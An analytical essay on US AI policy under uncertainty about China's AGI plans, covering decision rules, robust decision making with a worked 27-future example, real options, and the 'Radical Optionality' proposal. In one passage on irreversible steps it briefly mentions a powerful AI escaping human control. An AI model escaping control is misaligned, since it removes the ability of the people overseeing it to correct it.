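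Assuming the worst about China may also do more harm than the table shows. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that adding the word "China" to any proposal in Washington is enough to get it done. According to Transformer's article, the story of a race with China crowds out useful policy and damages international cooperation.

In the *Foreign Affairs* article *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) conclude that officials should debate competing AI strategies "with humility and caution", be ready to adapt their plans, and look for practical steps to take today, although the title might suggest Wald's rule. Their argument starts from the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each of which overturned an American administration's plans. Officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly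 failed to plan for the hardest situations those forces might produce.

This is advice to prepare for bad outcomes, which a government can do without treating them as certain. The argument does not require assuming the worst about China's intent, and it supports the hedge better than it supports racing. Chorev and Predd describe leading American and Chinese companies as racing to AGI, and they want measures that make the United States more competitive as well as safer, so they are not arguing for restraint either. In *Planning and Preparedness*, RAND's centre on the geopolitics of AGI similarly asks which investments would benefit societies whether or not a new risk appears, and finds that governments must develop the tools for a crisis long before it comes.

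### Options that nobody chooses

A weakness of Savage's rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options is best. Suppose an adviser proposes a state-run crash programme that would pay 70 if China accelerates and 40 otherwise. Its largest regret is 60, so nobody would choose it. But it raises the best available payoff against an accelerating China from 50 to 70, which adds 20 points to the regret of every other policy in that future. The largest regrets become 32 for the baseline, 24 for the hedge and 20 for racing, so under the rule the United States should now race instead of hedging.

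The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that the least-regret rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition under which adding an option should not change the decision unless the new option is chosen. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a policy is the sole best choice in even one future, somebody can make it the least-regret choice by adding a suitably designed alternative. Britain's National Grid uses the rule to decide each year which network projects to start, and Anderson and Zachary warn that planners who use it to choose between competing firms' projects are open to manipulation. American officials who used it to choose an AI policy would face lobbyists with at least as much at stake as those firms.

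The objection is serious, but officials can guard against the problem. A new option can change the choice in this way only if it would beat every existing policy in some future, so officials need to ask whether the crash programme could really be worth 70 against an accelerating China. If it could, the hedge falls 24 points short of what America might have achieved, and that ought to count against the hedge. Otherwise, they should take the programme off the list. They can also measure each policy against the median payoff in each future instead of the best one, a variant that Anderson and Zachary find harder to manipulate. The hedge then remains the choice whether or not the crash programme is on the list.

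Satisficing has the same problem if its standard is regret. Once the crash programme is available, no policy has a regret of 5 or less in every future. Adding the programme would not affect a standard based on payoffs, such as getting at least 45 whatever China does.

### How many futures to count

The choice under Starr's rule or Laplace's rule can change with how analysts divide up the possibilities, even when they have learned nothing new about China. Suppose they split Chinese acceleration into a race led by the state and a race led by companies, with the same payoffs for America. Racing is then the best policy in two of the four futures and ties with the baseline under Starr's rule. If they split acceleration three ways, racing wins outright. The choice under Laplace's rule changes if they split "not pursuing" into a China that wants better factories and a China that wants better weapons,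 because the baseline then averages 77 and the hedge 76.75.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes an investor who gives every possibility equal weight and changes an investment after learning that there is no life on Mars. The news changes the weights only because the question of life on Mars had split one possibility into two.

Splitting a future into identical parts has no effect on the rules of Wald, Savage and Hurwicz, but adding or removing a future can change their results. If analysts leave out Chinese acceleration, the baseline has no regret in any remaining future and the hedge wastes 3 points. Anderson and Zachary show that when planners are choosing a single quantity, such as how much to spend on preparations, at most two scenarios determine the least-regret answer under fairly general conditions. The planners could delete all the others without changing it.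 In their view, planners who adopt such rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios.

### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, and think a decision-maker should estimate them and choose the policy with the highest expected payoff. They argue that refusing to state the odds only hides them. In the illustration, the hedge is a better choice than the baseline only if the chance of Chinese acceleration is above 27%, and racing is better than the hedge only if that chance is above 56%. The threshold for racing is higher still if China might not be pursuing AGI at all. An official who wants to race "just to be safe" is therefore assuming that China is more likely than not to accelerate, and colleagues can't challenge that assumption if nobody states it.

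Savage himself later accepted this position. Three years after proposing the regret rule, he published axioms for rational choice and showed that anyone who obeys them must act as if maximising expected payoff under some set of probabilities. Anderson and Zachary accept that any rule that implies no probabilities will sometimes break an axiom of this kind.

Some choices are not consistent with any odds, though. In *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms*, the economist Daniel Ellsberg gives an example in which people bet on the color of a ball drawn from 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse, so no probabilities fit both.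 Ellsberg adds that none of the familiar decision rules, including those of Wald, Savage and Hurwicz, fits this pattern either. Anderson and Zachary construct a case with three policies and three futures in which no probabilities would make the least-regret policy the best one. A Bayesian can reply that such choices are mistakes.

Bayesians have no agreed way to choose the probabilities when the evidence is thin. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points to a long controversy over this in medical statistics, where researchers at least have trials to learn from. Nothing comparable exists for judging China's intent. Some Bayesians suggest a standard set of starting probabilities for cases with little evidence, but they disagree on which set, and the decision can depend on it.

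The Bayesian objection is right that officials should work out what their choice implies about the odds, which can also make it easier to agree. Suppose two advisers are certain that China is at least at the baseline pace, but one puts the chance of acceleration at 10% and the other at 70%. The first prefers the baseline policy and the second prefers racing. By their own estimates, each would lose 6 points by accepting the other's policy, but the first would lose only 1.9 by accepting the hedge and the second only 1.3. They can agree on the hedge while still disagreeing about China, provided they accept the nine payoffs in the table, which are themselves in dispute.

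## Testing a policy against many possible futures

Advisers would also disagree about the nine payoffs, which depend on how much being first is worth and how much danger racing adds. In robust decision making (RDM), a method developed at RAND for such disputes, analysts recalculate the results under many combinations of assumptions. They then look for the conditions in which each policy does badly, and for a policy that does acceptably in most of the futures they tried.

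### An argument about war games

RDM grew out of a dispute at RAND in the early 1980s about computer simulations of combat. According to Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, the dispute came to a head in April 1982, when Argentina seized the Falkland Islands and Britain sent a task force to retake them. Everyone knew which forces would fight, and the voyage left about two months for analysis. Sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were meant to provide insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody trusted the model's predictions.

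Lempert thinks the sceptics should have asked whether a model could have helped the British decide which forces to bring and how to use them. Britain won, but it lost a ship to an unexpectedly effective missile attack. Even perfect odds for a few chosen outcomes would not have settled those choices, and the British could have made a better decision without such odds.

In 1993 Steven Bankes, also at RAND, distinguished between two uses of models. A consolidative model combines the known facts about a system and, once checked against reality, can be used in place of the system. An exploratory model shows what follows from many different sets of assumptions, none of which the analyst treats as true. A model of an AGI race can only be exploratory, because there has been no such race to check it against.

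Most policy analysis follows the order "predict, then act", in which experts first agree on how likely each future is and then calculate which policy is best. RDM reverses this order. Analysts start with a proposed policy, find the futures in which it would fail, and ask the people responsible for it whether those futures are believable enough to justify changing it. Lempert calls the usual approach "agree-on-assumptions" and the reverse "agree-on-decisions". The reverse order has a political advantage. When a policy rests on a forecast, opponents can attack the forecast without ever discussing the policy, even though the policy may be much sounder.

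### The five steps in a study of carbon taxes

In an early use of the method, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments that want to cut greenhouse gas emissions should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon. Textbook economics favours a carbon price. Subsidies are politically popular but have a mixed record, and people's opinions of them often depend on their opinions of government.

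The first step is to frame the decision, which RAND analysts do with a table called XLRM. X stands for the uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control, L for the policy levers, R for the relationships between actions and results, and M for the measures of success. In the carbon study, the levers were a tax and a subsidy, which made four policies: neither, tax only, subsidy only, and both. The relationships came from a simulation in which many producers chose among high-, medium- and low-emission energy and learned about new technologies from others who had tried them. The uncertainties were 30 numbers in the simulation, such as how fast clean energy would become cheaper as more producers adopted it. The measures were the present value of world economic output and the level of mid-century emissions.

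Both the tax and the subsidy could adjust to events. The tax rose every year but dropped back to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy ended when the technology had won a large enough share of the market, or if it had not reached a minimum share after a set number of years.

The second step is to run every policy in many futures. Robalino and Lempert used a search program to pick 1,611 sets of values for the 30 uncertainties. The sets had to be as different as possible, but each had to reproduce the economic growth and energy use of 1950 to 2000. Even with that restriction, projected emissions in the middle of the century varied by up to a factor of ten.

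In the third step, analysts look for what the failures have in common. Doing nothing and relying on subsidies alone were consistently worse than the other two policies, so the study then compared the tax alone with the tax and subsidies combined. Five uncertainties mattered most for emissions. Four, including potential users' caution, determined how easily new technology would spread, and the fifth was the damage from climate change. The tax alone had lower regret than the combination only where technology spread easily or the damage was small.

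The fourth step is to show the trade-offs. Robalino and Lempert drew a chart with the probability of serious obstacles to new technology on one axis and the probability of high climate damage on the other, and marked which policy was better at each point. The combination was much better than the tax over most of the chart and only slightly worse elsewhere. Readers could find the point that matched their own beliefs and see which policy was better there.

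The fifth step is to use the test results to design better policies, and then test those. Analysts may also widen the search for futures that would overturn their conclusion. The carbon study had closely examined only six of its 30 dimensions of uncertainty, so Robalino and Lempert set a program to search the others for a counterexample. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none.

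They concluded that a carbon tax with technology subsidies was probably the most robust policy, even for people with only modest worries about climate damage or slow adoption. But they did not examine whether later legislatures would follow the rules for adjusting the tax and the subsidy. The American hedge also depends on later governments, since one president can prepare to speed up AI development and the next can let the preparations lapse.

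### Finding out where a policy fails

Robalino and Lempert found the weak points of each policy partly by studying charts. Analysts now usually use algorithms for this, in a procedure called scenario discovery. The analysts mark each simulated future as a success or a failure for the policy, and an algorithm looks for a short description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes. One common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the futures and trims a thin slice from the range of one uncertainty, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest proportion of failures. It repeats this process to produce a "box" of futures, such as all those with high climate damage and slow learning.

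Two scores describe how good a box is:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

A box that contains every future has full coverage but doesn't show what distinguishes the failures. As the algorithm trims the box, density usually rises and coverage falls. Trimming to a single failure would bring density to 100% but miss all the others, so analysts have to decide where to stop. They also prefer boxes with few conditions, because a description with seven conditions is hard to use in a meeting.

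A density of 90% means that the policy failed in 90% of the futures that the analysts chose to put in that box. This is not the probability of failure in the real world, which could be much higher or lower depending on how likely each of those futures is.

### Assumptions that carry the plan

RDM also borrows from assumption-based planning, which RAND developed to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners can use this method without a computer. They take a written plan and list its load-bearing assumptions, those that would make the plan fail if they were wrong. They then ask which ones could prove wrong during the plan's lifetime. For each vulnerable assumption, they look for shaping actions that make it more likely to hold, hedging actions that limit the harm if it does not, and signposts that would show it beginning to fail.

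A plan to keep American AI development at the baseline pace has one load-bearing assumption that China will not accelerate, or that America would notice in time if it did. The assumption is vulnerable because Chinese leaders could change course within the life of the plan. Talks with them about the dangers of hurrying would be a shaping action, and securing sites and electricity for extra data centres would be a hedging action. A Chinese effort to gather the country's scattered AI chips under one programme would be a signpost.

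A plan to race also depends on assumptions, including that being first brings a large and lasting advantage and that cutting back on safety work adds only a tolerable risk. Both are more about the technology than about China, so an official who is right about Chinese intent could still choose a bad plan.

### Framing American AI policy

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to an emerging AGI. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The advice also depended on how much time participants thought there was to act. The size of the first-mover advantage and the time available therefore both belong among the uncertainties in an XLRM table on American AI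 policy.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, varies the cost of AI accidents across several scenarios and compares the net benefits for countries and the world. Jackson finds that even a modest advantage in resilience could become a decisive competitive edge over time, which suggests testing resilience as a policy lever and using net national benefit to measure the results. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience, along with ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They want to keep as many long-term options open as possible, so how well a policy does this could be another measure.

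| | A full analysis might include | The illustration below uses |
|---|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | China's intent; the first-mover advantage; the danger added by racing; the time until AGI; how soon America would notice a Chinese acceleration | China's three cases, G and c |
| L: levers | Pace of development; preparations to speed up; intelligence on China; resilience; chip export controls; agreements with China | Baseline, accelerated and hedge |
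| R: relationships | RAND's payoff model; Root's sabotage game; a simulation of firms and governments | RAND's payoffs, plus the case in which China is not pursuing AGI |
| M: measures | Net national benefit; chance of a catastrophe; options left open | Regret, with anything above 5 points counted as a failure |

China's intent does not fit perfectly under X, because it may change in response to what the US does. Using a single measure also hides disagreement about whether economic gains can make up for a risk of catastrophe. RAND's payoffs include the possibility of catastrophe as one part of c, so a large enough economic gain can offset it. A full analysis would report the two separately, so that people who refuse to trade one for the other could still use the results.

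### Twenty-seven futures

The running example has so far used one value for G, the gain from racing when China is also racing, and one for c, the expected loss from the added danger. Suppose instead that G could be 6, 12 or 18 and c could be 10, 20 or 30. If the slower country still has a 30% chance of being first, those values of G correspond to first-mover advantages of 30, 60 and 90. Combining the values of G and c with the three cases for China gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 futures. The ranges are illustrative.

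Each policy's regret follows from the payoffs:

- If China is not pursuing AGI, the baseline is best, racing has a regret of c, and the hedge has a regret of 3 for the unused preparations.
- If China is at baseline, racing gains G − c. When that is negative, racing's regret is c − G and the hedge's is 3. When it is positive, racing is best, the baseline's regret is G − c, and the hedge's is 3 points more.
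- If China accelerates, racing is best and the baseline has a regret of G. The hedge recovers two thirds of G, so its regret is one third of G.

RDM does not require any particular rule for choosing among policies, but analysts often count the futures in which regret stays below a limit. With a limit of 5, the number of failures is as follows:

| | China not pursuing (9 futures) | China baseline (9) | China accelerated (9) | Total (27) |
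|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accelerated | 9 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| US baseline | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| US hedge | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

With so few futures, we can do the scenario discovery by hand. Several boxes describe the failures of racing:

| Box | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 27 | 14 | 100% | 52% |
| China not accelerated | 18 | 14 | 100% | 78% |
| China not accelerated, and c at least 20 | 12 | 11 | 79% | 92% |
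| China not pursuing | 9 | 9 | 64% | 100% |

"China not accelerated" means that China is either at baseline or not pursuing AGI. This box contains every failure of racing, but racing does acceptably in four of its 18 futures. Adding the condition that c is at least 20 removes three of those four, but it also removes three failures in which China is not pursuing AGI and the danger is low. An official who wants to race therefore has to argue either that China is accelerating or that the danger is small, and the second argument works only if China is at least trying to build AGI.

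The baseline's failures are easier to describe. The box "China accelerated" has a density of 100% and a coverage of 90%. The one failure outside it occurs when China is at baseline, G is 18 and c is 10. Racing is then the best policy because being first is worth a great deal and hurrying adds little danger.

The hedge fails only where G is 18. In three of its four failures, China accelerates and the hedge recovers 12 of the 18 points, leaving a regret of 6. In the fourth, China is at baseline and c is 10, so America has paid for preparations it does not use and also missed the 8 points it could have gained by racing.

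This result depends on the limit of 5. If the government would accept a regret of up to 10, the hedge fails in one future, the baseline in six and racing in ten. If it would accept only 2, the hedge fails in 24 futures, the baseline in ten and racing in 15. The hedge fails so often at this lower limit because it loses 3 points whenever America does not need the preparations. It suits a government that is willing to accept that loss for preparations it may never use.

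### From failures to probabilities, and to a better hedge

An official can use the counts to work out what they would have to believe to prefer one policy to another, although the counts are not estimates of how likely each policy is to fail. Suppose the nine combinations of G and c are equally likely, and China is certainly at the baseline pace or faster. Racing is then less likely to fail than the hedge only if the probability of Chinese acceleration is above 57%. If there is a 20% chance that China is not pursuing AGI, this threshold rises to 71%. The hedge is never more likely to fail than the baseline.

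In the carbon study, readers could use a chart to make the same kind of comparison. Here officials only have to judge whether the probability of Chinese acceleration is above or below 57%.

Knowing why the hedge fails also helps improve it. Suppose the government spent more on preparations, so that it would lose 4 points if they went unused but recover three quarters of G instead of two thirds. The largest regret against an accelerating China would fall from 6 to 4.5, and failures would drop from four to two. In both remaining failures, China is at baseline, c is 10 and G is 12 or 18.

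More preparation cannot fix these two failures, because the United States would still be waiting for a Chinese acceleration that never comes, even though it should already have sped up. To avoid them, the United States would have to watch for evidence about the technology as well as about China. If tests showed that faster development added little danger and early systems suggested a large advantage for whoever came first, those findings could justify speeding up even if Chinese laboratories had not changed pace.

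### What researchers have done so far

Nobody appears to have published a full RDM analysis of the US-China AI rivalry, though there are proposals for one and some related work that uses parts of the method.

*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces the method to people who work on AI governance. The opening article, *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, is based on a 2022 talk. Its sequel, *Rebooting AI Governance*, proposes a simulation in which governments, companies, civil society groups and users each follow their own rules and react to each other. Analysts would use XLRM to organise the simulation's inputs, then test policies across tens of thousands of futures to find robust ones. The article sketches two such models, one for fairness in AI systems and one for the risk of human extinction, and calls these attempts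 "very rough and preliminary".

Despite interest in exploratory modelling for AI policy, no one had built a working model by the middle of 2026. Drescher (2026) writes in *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance* that he had seen many forecasts and illustrative scenarios for AI but no computational exploratory modelling. He suggests building an open model that think tanks could adapt, perhaps with a consultancy to help them.

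Drescher's main example is a crisis over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. China might blockade or invade the island. TSMC might destroy its factories, defend them or lose them intact. Washington might have stockpiled chips beforehand, and the Dutch government might help restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Eight such questions with three answers each would produce 6,561 combinations, far more than a planning team could discuss one at a time.

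Drescher also sees dangers in the project. If several think tanks adapted the same model, they could all overlook the same thing, whereas their separate mistakes now partly cancel out. AI companies could also study an open model to predict what safety advocates would do and reach the relevant officials first.

RAND would be an obvious place for such an analysis. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre has run hundreds of immersive simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and others. In these "Day After" games, people respond to an imagined crisis, which helps show what officials might do and which problems they have not thought about. However, each game follows one path and takes up the participants' day, so even hundreds of games cannot cover as many combinations as a computer can run in minutes. Analysts could use the games to learn how governments might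 behave, and a model to test what happens if they behave differently.

Cost is one reason RDM is not more common. Lempert acknowledges that building the underlying model often makes the method too expensive to use, and calls for research on "RDM-lite", which would use expert judgment to build simpler models quickly. The 27-future example is even simpler and fits in a spreadsheet. Its main use is to show which disagreements matter before anyone pays for a larger model.

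### How far to trust the results

RDM removes the need to agree on probabilities, but analysts still have to choose a model and a range for each uncertainty. In the carbon study, each of the 1,611 futures had to reproduce 50 years of economic history, which gave some protection against bad choices. An AGI model has no comparable record to match, so its ranges come from judgment, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

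The results in this example depend heavily on the ranges chosen. Nine of racing's 14 failures occur when China is not pursuing AGI. If the team left out this case as too far-fetched, 18 futures would remain, in which racing fails five times, the baseline ten times and the hedge four. Racing would then look almost as robust as the hedge. If the team instead kept all three Chinese cases but thought G could not exceed 12, the hedge would never fail.

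Changing the model can matter even more. If, contrary to RAND's payoffs, each country that accelerates adds c to the danger, racing against a racing China gains G − c instead of G. Racing then fails in 19 of the 27 futures, while the baseline fails in only two. A hedge that commits the US to speed up whenever China does, and brings two thirds of both the gain and the extra danger, fails in six. Staying at the baseline is then the most robust policy, so having no hedge is better than having an automatic one.

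The equations in RAND's model leave out any danger added by a second racer, so a program could test a million values of G and c without finding a future that includes it. The 27 futures also leave out the mutual sabotage in Root's game.

The best available protection is to use several models. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends this "model pluralism" for policy analysis generally. For AI policy, analysts could run the same options through RAND's payoff model, Root's sabotage game and a version in which each racer adds danger, then report which conclusions hold in all three. They would also learn where more research would be most useful. In the example, whether a second racer makes a catastrophe more likely affects the ranking of policies as much as China's intent does, and spying on China would not answer that question.

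## What it is worth to keep a choice open

The hedge does well in most of the 27 futures because it lets the United States put off a decision until it knows more about China. In 1974, economists began to work out the value of such a delay. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in the United States and Claude Henry in France separately studied irreversible choices, such as whether to preserve a wild valley or flood it for a dam.

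Suppose the dam would be worth 60 points. Left wild, the valley is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, depending on whether a rare plant there turns out to be medically useful. The wild valley is worth 50 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds the dam. But if botanists will know in a year whether the plant is useful, the planner can wait and build the dam only if it is not. That plan is worth 80 on average, so waiting is better as long as the delay loses less than 20 points.

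Arrow and Fisher showed that this extra value exists even for a risk-neutral planner. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often. Both results depend on information arriving in time to affect the decision, because if the botanists learn nothing, waiting only delays the dam.

### How long to wait

In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck turned this idea into a rule for investors. A firm can pay a one-time fixed cost I for a project whose value V rises and falls unpredictably. By investing, the firm gives up the chance to wait and see whether the project turns out badly. That chance has value, which the usual advice to invest as soon as V exceeds I leaves out.

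The firm should instead choose a target value, V*, and invest when the project reaches it. Today, that plan is worth

(V* − I) × (V/V*)^b.

The first part is the profit at the target. The second is a discount for the time it may take to get there, and b, which is always greater than one, measures how quickly the discount grows as the firm sets its target higher. The best target is

V* = [b/(b − 1)] × I.

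If b is 2, the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. More uncertainty lowers b and raises the target, because large swings in value make a distant target easier to reach. With an interest rate of 4% and a project that would pay out 4% of its value each year, b is 2 if the value typically moves by 20% a year. If it moves by 40%, b falls to about 1.37 and the firm should wait until the project is worth 3.7 times its cost.

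The rule suggests some caution about racing when it wins by only a small margin. With G at 12 and c at 10, racing beats the baseline by 2 points even if China is at baseline. If estimates of both numbers are still changing and some of the danger is irreversible, 2 points may be too small a margin to justify racing. But the required margin depends on b, which nobody can measure for AGI. The rule also assumes that the opportunity will still exist later, which may be false if a rival can act first.

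### When preparation counts as an option

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a practical step later. *Real Options Analysis* credits Stewart Myers with coining the term in 1977, when he applied the theory of pricing financial options to investments such as staged research. The term has since become popular with managers, partly because they can describe almost any spending as "buying an option".

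Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that a series of investments is not an option just because each one leads to the next. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, reduces their argument to three conditions: a credible right to act, a limited loss and a real decision later.

The American hedge provides a credible right to speed up only if the country could in fact do so. A reserved site provides no such right if connecting it to electricity would take five years, or if the companies that own the chips have not agreed to share them. *Resource Allocation and Firm Boundaries* (2017) explains that firms have to pay for options beforehand because what they can do later depends on what they have already built. Likewise, the United States needs a hedge because it cannot speed up overnight.

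The loss is limited if the preparations take away no more than 3 points. It could be larger if officials kept adding to the preparations each year, or if companies began using the extra sites to race.

Adner and Levinthal focus on the later decision. They argue that an option is flexible because it can be abandoned, and that organisations are bad at abandoning projects. Failure is hard to prove, because a team that misses its target can always say it needed more time. The managers running a project also have different incentives from the executives judging it. Adner and Levinthal recommend fixing a project's scope and deadline in advance, although they admit that strict limits may waste useful discoveries made along the way.

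An American agency in charge of idle data-centre sites would have the same problem. It could always argue that China was about to start racing toward AGI. Congress could make the preparations lapse on a set date unless it voted to renew them, so someone would have to make the case for them again.

Tewari, a venture investor, compares three ways for a company to approach new AI: deploy it now, run a small pilot, or wait. Waiting is free, but the company learns nothing about its own operations. A pilot is better than waiting only if the ability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. Greater uncertainty about future AI makes both the pilot and waiting more valuable, because the company can still decline to deploy if the technology disappoints. The hedge resembles a pilot, and baseline development is closer to waiting.

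### The price of the hedge

Let k be the cost of preparations that America never uses, and r the share of G that it recovers by speeding up after China does. Compared with the baseline, the hedge loses k if China does not accelerate and gains rG if it does. With q as the probability that China accelerates, the hedge is better when

q > k/(k + rG).

In the running example, k is 3 and rG is 8, which gives the 27% threshold found earlier. If China is not accelerating, it doesn't matter whether it is at baseline or not pursuing AGI, because unused preparations lose 3 points either way.

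The hedge also beats racing when q is below 56%, as long as China is at least at baseline. It beats racing whenever the chance that China is not pursuing AGI is above 4/21 (about 19%), even if all the remaining probability is on Chinese acceleration.

These thresholds depend on how quickly America can respond. Suppose AGI arrives 24 months after China accelerates, and America loses an equal share of G for each month it delays. An eight-month delay then lets it recover two-thirds of G, as in the running example.

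| Months to respond | Points recovered (rG) | Hedge beats baseline if q is above | Hedge beats racing if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 23% | 71% |
| 8 | 8 | 27% | 56% |
| 12 | 6 | 33% | 45% |
| 15 | 4.5 | 40% | 40% |
| 18 | 3 | 50% | 36% |

If the response takes 15 months, the range of probabilities in which the hedge is best shrinks to a single point. If it takes longer, an official who thinks China is likely to accelerate should race at once, and one who thinks it unlikely should save the money. In general, the hedge stops improving the average payoff when r falls to k/(c − G), which is 3/8 here.

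The time available matters as much as the delay. If AGI arrived 12 months after China accelerated, any delay longer than seven and a half months would make the hedge useless. People who expect very rapid progress therefore have less reason to rely on a hedge, unless the United States could carry it out within weeks.

The delay includes the time to notice what China is doing, agree on a response, connect the electricity and get the chips working together. At q = 0.4, cutting the delay from 12 months to 8 is worth 0.8 points on average, which would justify raising the cost of unused preparations by up to 1.3 points. A government could get part of this improvement at little expense by settling in advance who has the authority to decide.

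### Options to wait, speed up, stop and cooperate

The hedge is an option to speed up, but the US could also pay to keep other choices open.

Good security lets a developer keep the option of holding back a model until it is safer to release. As Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* (2026), a laboratory that finds dangerous capabilities in an unreleased model can delay its release while others prepare, but only if nobody has stolen the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

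Keeping the option to stop requires a lead over competitors. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a fallback plan in case there is no global pause. The leading companies, if they take the danger seriously, would pause together for as long as their lead over the next company lasts. They would spend that time on research to prevent misalignment, and release their systems just before being overtaken.

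An option to cooperate requires a way to check that the other side is keeping its promises. Alexander wants people to prepare the technology that could verify a treaty to pause AI. Without it, the US and China might be unable to agree on a pause even if both wanted one.

These options can conflict. Alexander uses "SURA" for the view that careful companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Alexander objects that a company that stops alone may lose its lead, and with it the chance of a useful joint pause later. But a company that races to protect its lead may make a treaty harder to reach.

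A government can cancel a data centre or restart a paused project at some cost, but other steps are permanent. It cannot recover model weights once a foreign power has copied them or a company has published them. It has little hope of getting advanced chips back once they have been sold abroad. And it may have no second chance if a powerful AI escapes human control.

Laws can in principle be reversed, but this is often hard in practice. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, without putting federal rules in their place. The Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would probably not have corrected the measure quickly if it had passed and proved to be a mistake.

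Restraint can also be irreversible, because a country may never regain a lead it has given up. Keeping choices open therefore means avoiding whichever permanent loss is worse, which does not necessarily mean slower development. Delay is worth most when useful information is expected.

### "Radical Optionality"

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, have written the fullest case for basing AI policy on this idea. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation now while rapidly building the ability to regulate well later. Their argument rests on four assumptions:

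- Within ten years, there may be "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and dangers it will bring, or how best to manage them.
- A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will eventually need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions to provide that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

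Winter and Bullock oppose leaving AI to the market because they think that would work only if AI never becomes very powerful. Hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons without restriction. They also oppose strict rules made in advance, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. For example, Congress passed a law on home audio taping in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete.

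Most of the measures proposed for now concern information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive findings privately to the government, and independent auditors would later check both. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Employees who told the government about serious dangers would have legal protection even if their company had broken no law. Agencies would share what they learned with each other and with close allies.

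Winter and Bullock would also give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent legal basis and more money to test models. Britain's equivalent receives about ten times as much funding. The government would set voluntary security standards for laboratories and could make them a condition of federal contracts. It would hire more AI experts than it needs now and might keep private specialists in reserve for emergencies.

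They want rules that can change as the technology does. A 2024 California bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the bill's definition much faster than the legislature. Another possibility is an "if-then" rule, which takes effect only when a stated condition is met.

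The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would put almost unlimited money and political effort into it. They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of improving how transformative AI arrives would make it worth taking. They do not apply this reasoning to measures that slow innovation, although the stakes would seem to justify some of those too. They argue that AI might prevent catastrophes as well as cause them, and that authoritarian countries would continue the research anyway.

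The essay considers the objection that a government with the power to regulate will start finding things to regulate. Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials should supervise the agencies, and that gathering information and hiring experts give a government little new power to abuse. Bullock (2026) admits that he cannot rule out abuse.

They take deliberate misuse more seriously. A government could use its control over AI to entrench itself or punish its opponents, and they cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as an example of officials appearing to abuse emergency powers. They therefore do not propose wider emergency powers, and suggest requiring officials to use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders. They accept that flexible rules can reduce public participation, but think an unprepared government is more likely to respond to a crisis undemocratically.

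Some people would rather rely on private regulators. Winter and Bullock welcome them but note that the leading proposals still need a competent public office to license and supervise those regulators. Companies acting alone could not force a reckless competitor to follow their standards.

Two other complaints came up when Bullock appeared on the Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*: that the strategy is convenient for industry, and that governments lack the political will to carry it out. The first has some merit, since companies would avoid strict rules now in exchange for reports that cost them little. In writing, Bullock argues that competent regulators would benefit both the companies and the public, because without them a sudden public demand for regulation could produce clumsy rules. He tells those who want strict rules immediately that his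 approach would still be better than the status quo.

Winter and Bullock argue that their measures are politically much more realistic than an international ban or a moratorium on data centres. California and New York have already passed transparency laws. But Winter and Bullock doubt that the Trump administration will restore federal reporting requirements, and they say Congress has treated a bill to create a federal testing programme as a way to send a message, with no serious chance of passing.

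This is the weakest part of the strategy. Companies benefit from light regulation immediately, but the public gets the option to act later only if governments fund staff and testing and grant the legal authority. Without these, the strategy amounts to leaving AI to the market. Even a well-informed agency would fail the test of a credible right if it had no power to act on a danger it discovered. Winter and Bullock would need to say more about which powers should be ready in advance, especially since they are reluctant to expand emergency powers.

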